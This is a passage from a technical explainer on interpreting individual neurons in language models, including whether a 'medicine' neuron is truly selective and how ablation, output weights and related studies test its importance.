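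Another feature responds to DNA sequences, and much of its apparent decline in selectivity came from the labels. The team used an automatic rule that recognised strings of the letters A, T, C and G. At low activations, many tokens failed the rule, which made the feature look unselective. But when the team read samples from four activation levels, nearly all the tokens that had failed were DNA that the rule had missed, for example because of a space between groups of letters. A medicine neuron could look unselective for the same reason if its weaker activations fell on medical web pages that the Pile does not label as PubMed.

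These results give a strong reason to check a neuron's whole activation range, but they don't reliably show how often domain neurons fail that check. Even Pythia-70M has 24 times as many MLP neurons as the model studied here. The study also compared neurons in general with learned features, rather than selecting neurons whose top examples suggested a domain.

### Confidence or separate ranges?

Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 5 on medical text and is 1 on another passage. The lower value might mean that the passage contains weak signs of medicine. Or the neuron might represent medicine with values near 5 and something else, such as Go code, with values near 1. Bricken and colleagues favour the first explanation, reporting that a feature's activation seems to reflect its "intensity" or "confidence", as they would expect under superposition.

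Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, argue for separate ranges. They studied BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B on labelled datasets such as AG News, whose articles fall into four classes: world, sports, business, and science and technology. For each class, a neuron's values followed a roughly normal distribution. The team therefore assigned each class the range

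$$[\mu - 2.5\sigma,\ \mu + 2.5\sigma]$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's values on that class. For a normal distribution, this range covers almost 99% of the values.

Haider and colleagues say in the abstract of the 2026 journal version that the distributions have "minimal overlap", but the results in their appendix are more mixed. There, they measure the overlap between every pair of classes in a dataset. Each cell below gives the share of comparisons with less than 25% overlap, then the share with more than 75%.

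| Model | DBpedia (14 classes) | AG News (4 classes) | Emotions (6 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86% / 4% | 52% / 13% | 56% / 12% |
| GPT-2 | 67% / 9% | 23% / 24% | 22% / 26% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27% / 24% | 18% / 28% | 4% / 42% |

"Minimal overlap" fits BERT on DBpedia but not GPT-2 on AG News, where about half of the comparisons have more than 50% overlap. The researchers also acknowledge in their limitations that the distributions partially overlap. They had fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 to distinguish these classes, which should push the classes' activations apart near the output. Llama had no such training and shows much more overlap.

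The ranges are wide, so complete separation is hard. If two classes have the same standard deviation, their ranges overlap unless their means are at least 5 standard deviations apart. With means 2 standard deviations apart, the AUROC between the classes would be 0.92, but the ranges would still share 60% of their length.

Haider and colleagues also tested the ranges by erasing one class at a time. On DBpedia, setting whole neurons to zero in GPT-2 reduced accuracy by 81 percentage points on the target class and by 15 on the other classes. Setting only the values in the target's range to zero reduced accuracy by 78 and 1.5 points. This is good evidence that the classes occupy different ranges in that model. In Llama, however, erasing only the range still reduced accuracy on the other classes by 66 points, compared with 91 for whole neurons. Changing fewer values should reduce accuracy less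 anyway, so a control that zeroed an equal number of randomly chosen values would make the comparison more informative.

Their reading of example texts is less persuasive because it was not blind. They asked Gemini Pro to identify the shared meaning of texts from the bottom, middle and top of a neuron's range, but they also gave it the class labels and each text's position in the range.

Members of the same research group later measured the overlap more systematically. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, gave each neuron a separability score from 0, for identical distributions across classes, to 1, for distributions with no overlap. For $k$ classes with activation distributions $f_1, \ldots, f_k$ and average distribution $M$, the score is

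$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

where $H$ is entropy in bits. When the classes are equally common, $D^2$ is the fraction of the information needed to identify the class that the neuron's value provides.

| Units in Gemma-2-2B | AG News | DBpedia | Emotions | Parts of speech | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state neurons | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
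| Features, autoencoder of width 16,000 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Features, autoencoder of width 65,000 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

A neuron with a score of 0.37 provides about 14% of the information needed to identify the class, so its values for different classes must overlap heavily. Fereidouni and colleagues plotted some neurons whose values for different classes overlapped completely and others whose values were clearly separable.

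The learned features scored higher, in line with the 2023 results from the one-layer model. However, the scoring rule gives a perfect 1 to any unit whose activations all belong to a single class. A sparse feature that fired only a few times could easily meet that condition by chance, so part of the learned features' advantage may come from the rule.

Both studies used entries of a layer's hidden-state vector, not MLP neurons. The nonlinearity gives MLP neurons an "off" state that hidden-state entries lack, so their activations may be distributed differently. Plotting a suspected medicine neuron's activations separately for each kind of text would directly test whether some activation ranges are reserved for other kinds of text. If values near 1 were reserved for Go code, the plot would show a peak for Go around 1 and little medical text there. If activation reflects confidence, weak activations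 should occur on medical text with few clues and on other text that resembles it, and the share of medical text should rise steadily with activation.

The invented neuron fits the confidence reading better. Half of the medical tokens it fires on have activations between 0 and 1, so that range can't be reserved for non-medical text.

### Several descriptions for one neuron

If a neuron responds to several things, one way to make its label more accurate is to write a separate description for each. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, automated this with a group of language-model agents. The process has four stages:

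1. Collect the text that activates the neuron most strongly from a chatbot dataset and a large web corpus.
2. Write one long description that keeps every plausible pattern.
3. Split the description into simple conditions and cluster those with similar meanings.
4. Choose a description for each cluster, measure how well it predicts the neuron's activations, and rewrite it. The scores mostly levelled off after about five rounds.

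The method found an average of 2.2 to 2.5 clusters per neuron in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, and 4.5 to 5.5 in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer. Rewriting the descriptions raised their correlation-based scores by about 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.66.

These counts can be higher than the number of unrelated features a neuron has. Liu and colleagues cluster pieces of a written description, so a cutlery neuron could get separate clusters for knives, forks and spoons. The description also deliberately includes every plausible pattern, which probably raises the counts. A medicine neuron would still deserve its label if its clusters were clinical trials, dosages and symptoms, but not if they were clinical trials and Go code.

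NeuronScope also starts from high-activation text, so it can miss anything that appears only at lower activations. If a neuron's strongest activations are all on medical text, the method may produce several good descriptions of that text and none of the Go code that activates the neuron more weakly. Running it separately on samples from each activation band would avoid this problem and show whether a description applies to one band or the whole range.

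### How much do weak activations matter?

One could defend the "medicine" label by arguing that weak activations hardly affect the model's output. A neuron's contribution to the residual stream is proportional to its activation, so if nearly all the false positives are weak, the neuron might affect predictions mainly on medical text.

The argument that larger activations have larger effects is strongest for one-layer models. Bricken and colleagues explain that in these models, a feature's effect on the scores for possible next tokens is proportional to its activation, apart from a rescaling step. In deeper models, later layers can amplify or cancel what a neuron adds. The researchers still expect larger activations to have larger effects there, but acknowledge that there is no conclusive argument for this.

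Small effects can also add up, and the invented neuron fires 735 times as often between 0 and 1 as above 4. But weighting by activation may exaggerate the importance of weak activations, because the KL divergence between the model's predicted probabilities before and after a small change in the scores grows roughly with the square of that change. Weighting by squared activation raises the neuron's medical share from 28% to 48%, so slightly more than half still comes from other text.

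The reply works well for the Arabic feature because most of its activation falls on Arabic. For the invented neuron, it works only above a stated threshold. It is true and useful to say that 80% of this neuron's firings above an activation of 2 are medical, but saying only that it "fires on medical text" leaves out most of its behaviour. None of these weightings measures the effect on predictions, which has to be measured by ablation.

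### How often do domain labels fail?

No published study appears to measure how often neurons with domain labels are unselective at weaker activations. The nearest results cover broader groups of neurons or only the strongest activations. The median score of 0 in the one-layer model is for neurons in general, and the average precision of 50% that Huang and colleagues found is for GPT-4's labels of every kind. The low success rate for compound words in Qwen and Gemma measures whether a chosen neuron's strongest examples contain the target phrase.

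By contrast, the context neurons for French, Go code and patents appeared highly selective over their whole activation range. But Gurnee and colleagues chose them as clear examples, so they show that good domain neurons exist but not how common they are.

To estimate a failure rate, researchers would need to choose neurons by a fixed rule, such as having at least 18 of their top 20 examples from one domain, and measure every neuron that qualified. They would also need to define failure in advance, for example as activation-weighted precision below 50% in ordinary text. A random sample of 50 neurons would give a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points if the true failure rate were near one half. Separate estimates for early and middle layers would be more useful than one overall figure, because superposition seems to be more common in early layers.

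## Whether the neuron matters to predictions on medical text

A neuron that fires only on medical text could still have almost no influence on how the model continues that text. Its output weights may be tiny, or many other neurons may supply the same information. Selectivity scores don't measure this influence, so researchers have to change the neuron's activation and compare the model's predictions before and after.

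### Ablation, step by step

Ablation fixes a neuron's activation to a constant, so that it no longer depends on the text. For a suspected medicine neuron, the procedure is:

1. Collect text from several domains, such as clinical abstracts, biology papers, Go code and random web pages.
2. Run the model normally and record its loss on every token. The loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.
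3. Run the model on the same text with the neuron fixed to a constant at every position. The later layers recompute their outputs from the altered residual stream.
4. Average the change in loss separately for each domain.
5. Repeat the test with other neurons from the same layer.

For a domain $D$, the result of step 4 is

$$\Delta_D = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{t \in D} \ln\frac{p_t}{p_t^{\text{abl}}}$$

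where $p_t$ and $p_t^{\text{abl}}$ are the probabilities of the correct token $t$ before and after ablation. If ablation lowers this probability from 20% to 18%, the loss on that token rises by about 0.1, from 1.6 to 1.7.

The neurons in step 5 should be about as active on medical text as the candidate. A neuron that fires on most tokens of an abstract alters the residual stream at most positions, so removing it may disturb predictions there regardless of what it represents. If ablating the candidate raises medical loss by 3% and ablating similarly active neurons raises it by 2.5%, the candidate matters only slightly more to medical predictions than they do.

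### Zero or the mean?

Ideally, the constant that replaces the neuron's activation is the value the neuron would have on text with no sign of medicine. For a GeLU neuron that is usually off, that value is close to zero. But another neuron might have an activation near 3 on ordinary text and near 5 on medical text. The later layers were trained with the neuron near 3, so setting it to zero could damage predictions even on nonmedical text such as Go code, while setting it to 3 would remove only the medical signal.

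To remove the neuron's average medical signal, the mean also has to come from non-medical text. The invented neuron from the scoring example averages 0.73 on medical tokens and 0.10 on others. Fixing it at 0.73 removes its variation between tokens but keeps the average medical signal, so a context neuron could look unimportant. Fixing it at 0.10 removes that signal, while fixing it at 0.41, the mean of a half-medical sample, would leave about half of it.

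The choice of ablation value can change the results. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) ablated growing sets of units in image classifiers and found that setting them to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean. They point out that giving a unit a value it rarely takes could itself harm performance. Their units used ReLU, so zero was probably a common value for many of them and the mean was an unusual one. For a neuron in GPT-2 or Pythia, it is worth reporting results with both zero and the non-medical mean.

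### When other neurons compensate

The model may use the medical information even if removing the neuron has little effect, because other neurons may carry it too. Suppose three neurons each add 2 to the log-odds of the correct next token, which would be −1 without them. Removing one neuron lowers the token's probability from about 0.99 to 0.95, while removing all three lowers it to about 0.27.

| Neurons ablated | Log-odds | Probability of the correct token | Loss |
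|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 |
| Any one | 3 | 95.3% | 0.049 |
| All three | −1 | 26.9% | 1.313 |

Ablating each of the three neurons separately raises the loss by about 0.04, and these increases add up to about 0.13. Ablating all three together raises it by 1.31, ten times that sum.

Leavitt and Morcos give this kind of redundancy as one reason single-unit ablation can mislead. A researcher can test for it by ranking neurons by medical score and ablating the top 1, 5 and 20, then ablating equally large sets of comparison neurons as a control. If ablating the top neuron alone has little effect but ablating the top 20 has a large one, that neuron is probably one of several that carry the information.

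### French and German neurons in Pythia

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the context neurons they had found with sparse probes, setting each to zero on every token. In Pythia-70M, ablating one neuron raised the loss on each French sequence by 8% on average. The ablations had almost no effect on other contexts. If the original loss were 3, an 8% increase would mean that the probability of the correct token typically fell by about a fifth.

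In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, ablating one context neuron raised the loss by 0.2%. Gurnee and colleagues do not say which context this was for, and the example neurons they published from that model respond to Pile sources rather than languages. The difference from the smaller model may therefore reflect the kind of text as well as model size. The larger model has about 43 times as many MLP neurons, and the effect was 40 times smaller. This would fit the larger model spreading the same information over more neurons, but two measurements are too few to establish a trend.

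Ablating some selective neurons in the same study barely changed the model's performance. The team ablated individual neurons that responded to people's gender, occupation or whether they were alive, then tested how well the model classified people by those properties. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that an earlier part of the model may already have computed the property, or other neurons may have made up for the missing one.

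In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) studied a German neuron in Pythia-70M in more detail. They trained one-neuron probes to distinguish German from English in European Parliament proceedings. The best neuron, number 669 in layer 3, reached an F1 of 0.97 on a balanced test set. Fixing its activation at its mean on English text raised the fully trained model's loss on German by more than 10%.

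EleutherAI published copies of Pythia from many points in training, called checkpoints, so the team could also see when the neuron became important. The neuron detected German with an F1 of 0.9 by checkpoint 13, but ablating it at checkpoint 20 raised German loss by only 0.4%. The effect grew to more than 10% by checkpoint 100. So for a long stretch of training, the neuron detected German accurately but hardly affected the model's predictions.

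The team found 229 neurons that had an F1 above 0.85 at some point in training. For most of them, ablation had no noticeable effect on either German or English. This is strong evidence that a neuron can be selective without being important, but it mainly concerns early training. Most of these neurons lost their selectivity between checkpoints 10 and 15, and the published comparison measures ablation effects only every ten checkpoints, so many of the measurements were taken after the neurons had stopped being selective.

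### Direct and indirect effects

A neuron can change a prediction directly, by adding to the final residual stream, or indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. Quirke and colleagues separated the two for the German neuron:

- For the direct effect, they ran the model normally and saved the activations of the later layers. They then ablated the neuron in a second run but pasted in the saved activations, so the later layers could not react.
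- For the indirect effect, they saved the later activations from a run with the neuron ablated. They then pasted these into a run with the neuron intact, so only the later layers' reaction remained.

Both effects were large. The direct effect raised the scores of common German tokens. The indirect effect came partly from later neurons that complete common German three-token sequences, or trigrams, only when the German neuron is active. Ablating the German neuron more than doubled the loss on a set of such trigrams. The team had selected trigrams that depended heavily on the neuron, so the increase doesn't apply to German trigrams in general.

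A medicine neuron could work the same way. After "myocardial", for example, a later neuron might raise the score of "infarction" only when the medicine neuron is active. The medicine neuron would then matter to the prediction even if its own output weights had no direct effect on that score.

The checkpoints also show a limit of ablation. Ablating the German neuron showed that the finished model relied on it to predict the German trigrams, but earlier in training the model predicted them almost as well without relying on it. Quirke and colleagues suspect that relying on the neuron reduces interference from superposition by keeping the trigram neurons inactive on other text.

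### Ablating universal neurons in GPT-2

In a 2025 study of five GPT-2 small models, Nandan and colleagues ablated groups of neurons by setting their outputs to zero. They ablated all universal neurons, which have close counterparts in models trained from other seeds, and non-universal neurons as a control. They measured the rise in loss and the KL divergence between the predictions before and after ablation. The KL divergence also detects changes that leave the correct token's probability unchanged.

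Ablating the universal neurons had a much larger effect on both measures, although they were only about 5% of the total. The difference held at all three checkpoints and at universality thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6. The paper says that ablating "all non-universal neurons" changed the output very little, but that would be about 94% of the model's MLP neurons, so the claim is hard to believe if taken literally. The control set was probably smaller, but the paper doesn't make its size clear. If it had fewer neurons than the universal set, part of the difference could come from the number of neurons removed.

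These results provide little evidence about domain neurons in particular. The effect was by far the largest in the first layer, where many universal neurons respond to single words. Universal neurons also tend to have large weights, so removing one should change the residual stream more than removing a typical neuron. A stronger test would be to ablate each universal neuron that responds to a domain and measure the loss on that domain.

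### Reading the output weights

Researchers can estimate a neuron's direct effect without running any text. The model turns its final residual stream into one score per vocabulary token by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. Multiplying the neuron's output weights by the same matrix gives

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{w}_{\text{out}} W_U$$

Each entry of $\mathbf{z}$ is how much one unit of activation changes the corresponding token's score, ignoring the final normalisation. If the entry for "patients" is 0.4 and the neuron's activation is 3, the neuron adds 1.2 to the score and multiplies the token's odds by about 3.3, provided the other scores stay the same. A probability of 1% would rise to about 3%.

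Quirke and colleagues applied this calculation to the German neuron. They took the 200 most frequent tokens in each language and removed those common to both, leaving 188 per language. The neuron strongly raised the average score of the German tokens and had almost no effect on the English ones.

For a medicine neuron, the highest entries might be "patients", "clinical", "dose" and "mg". If they were instead "Methods", "Conclusions" and "significantly", the neuron would be promoting words typical of research abstracts, and "medicine" would be a poor description of its direct effect. A mixture of medical words and Go keywords would suggest a second function that may not appear in the neuron's strongest examples.

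A neuron's output can also add detail to a label based on input text. Gurnee and colleagues examined neurons that always fire on punctuation at the end of a sentence. These neurons raise the scores of most capitalised tokens and lower those of most lowercase ones, as expected before a new sentence. But the lowercase tokens with the largest increases included "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that the neurons also help the model write web addresses.

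A medicine neuron could improve predictions on medical text without promoting medical words, by lowering the scores of words that are likely in other contexts, such as "phone" after "cell". Ablating it would raise the loss on medical text because these wrong continuations would become more likely. Its function would show in the tokens it suppresses most, so a list of only the tokens it promotes would miss it.

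Entropy neurons regulate the prediction's confidence. They lengthen the residual stream vector along directions that have little effect on any token's score, so the final normalisation shrinks all the scores. If three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, halving the scores leaves their order unchanged but lowers the top token's probability from 87% to 67%. A neuron that did this on medical text would affect the loss there, but nothing in $\mathbf{z}$ would look medical.

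Output weights also can't show indirect effects, which may be the main way neurons in early and middle layers matter. An uninformative list is therefore only weak evidence against the claim that a neuron helps predict medical words, though a medical-looking list supports it.

### Splitting one neuron's weights into groups

A single ranked list is hard to read if a neuron promotes several kinds of tokens. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, April 2026) introduced ROTATE, a method that splits a neuron's weights into several directions, called vocabulary channels, each tied to a small group of related tokens.

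The method relies on kurtosis, which is high when a direction strongly affects a few tokens and hardly changes the rest. Earlier researchers had identified neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that promote a single concept. The typical one had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama and 95% in OLMo.

For a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$, ROTATE searches for a rotated vector $\mathbf{v}$ that minimises

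$$-\lambda \log\bigl(1 + \mathrm{Kurt}(\mathbf{v}W_U)\bigr) + 1 - \cos(\mathbf{w}, \mathbf{v})$$

The first term favours directions that affect few tokens, the cosine keeps $\mathbf{v}$ close to the original weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. After finding a channel, the method masks its most extreme tokens and searches again, 50 times per weight vector. It finds channels without using any text, so it could still find a function that is rare in every corpus.

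Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Llama-3.1-8B. They removed one channel from a neuron's output weights, then used a prompt that makes the model put the remaining vector into words. Removing a channel made its tokens 87% to 90% less frequent. Removing a different channel made those tokens 14% to 24% more frequent on average, with wide variation between cases.

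They removed a channel from the neuron's input weights, which determine when it fires. The neuron's activation then fell towards zero on text they had matched to that channel and stayed nearly the same on other text. This result follows partly from the matching, because they assigned each text to the channel with which it had the largest dot product. In a more informative, independent check, a language model wrote examples from each channel's description. For 46% to 71% of channels, depending on the layer, the neuron was significantly more active on those examples than on neutral text. The corresponding figure for comparable sparse-autoencoder features was 33% to 49%.

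For a medicine neuron, ROTATE might find one channel with "patients" and "clinical" and another with Go keywords. This would be a useful lead, but it wouldn't show how often the neuron fires on Go code or how much either channel affects the loss on ordinary text. Avrahamy and colleagues didn't test ROTATE on GPT-2 or Pythia, but they say it also works with the simpler kind of MLP layer those models use.

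### The challenge from image models

The best-known evidence that selective units are not necessarily important comes from image classifiers. Morcos and colleagues ablated individual units in three networks and correlated each unit's effect on overall test loss with its selectivity for one class of image. They measured selectivity with the class-mean index and used Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The correlation was only 0.095 in a small network that classified handwritten digits. It was −0.428 in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, so the more selective units in that network tended to have less effect on the loss.

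Early layers produced most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. The class-mean index is a poor measure of selectivity, as the Monarch butterfly unit showed, but this probably doesn't explain the result, because Morcos and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they repeated the analysis with mutual information. Mutual information measures how much knowing a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class.

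A 2018 reply, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, argues that overall performance is the wrong thing to measure. Ablating one unit often greatly reduced accuracy on a few classes, and a unit's selectivity was a reasonably good predictor of its importance to specific classes. Leavitt and Morcos point out that, in this work, the class harmed was not always the one the unit was selective for, and that gains on other classes often offset the loss, leaving overall accuracy unchanged.

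The same problem would affect a medicine neuron. If ablation raises the loss by 5% on medical text and medical text makes up 3% of the sample, the overall loss rises by only about 0.15%. Measuring the loss on each domain separately avoids this.

Leavitt and Morcos raised a more basic objection in 2020. Ablation removes a neuron from a network that developed with that neuron in place, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons at all. Their training penalty on selectivity, described earlier, avoids this problem. In one network, it cut average selectivity by a factor of about 20, almost to zero, but accuracy fell by only about 2%. Even the most selective combinations of units they could find became less selective, so the selectivity had not simply moved from single units to combinations. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), they suggest that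 single-neuron class selectivity may be a "red herring" for understanding how networks function.

That conclusion applies only partly to language models. Leavitt and Morcos limit their findings to convolutional networks that classify images. Such a network outputs the image class itself, whereas a language model uses the domain as context for predicting thousands of different tokens. Earlier results in language models were mixed. Leavitt and Morcos cite one study in which ablating units selective for linguistic features did more damage than ablating less selective ones, and another in which ablating a well-known "sentiment neuron" had unclear effects.

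The Pythia results support a weaker version of the challenge. The French and German neurons clearly mattered to predictions in their languages, so selective neurons can be important in a small language model. However, many other German neurons had no noticeable effect, so selectivity alone does not establish importance. Researchers could separately test whether a language model needs selective neurons by training a small Pythia model with a penalty on domain selectivity and comparing its loss on PubMed abstracts with that of an ordinary copy.

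### Firing and effect together

A neuron can fire selectively on medical text, selectively affect predictions on medical text, do both, or do neither. A researcher needs activation scores to choose the row in the table below and ablation by domain to choose the column.

| | Ablation raises loss mainly on medical text | Ablation has little effect, or a similar effect on all text |
|---|---|---|
| **Fires mainly on medical text** | The label fits both the neuron's firing and its effect, as with the French neuron in Pythia-70M. | Other neurons may carry the same information, or later layers may make little use of it. If the loss rises everywhere, zero may be the wrong constant. |
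| **Fires on many kinds of text** | Its strong medical activations may do most of the work, or later layers may use it mainly in medical contexts. | "Medicine" is a poor label for both its firing and its measured effect. |
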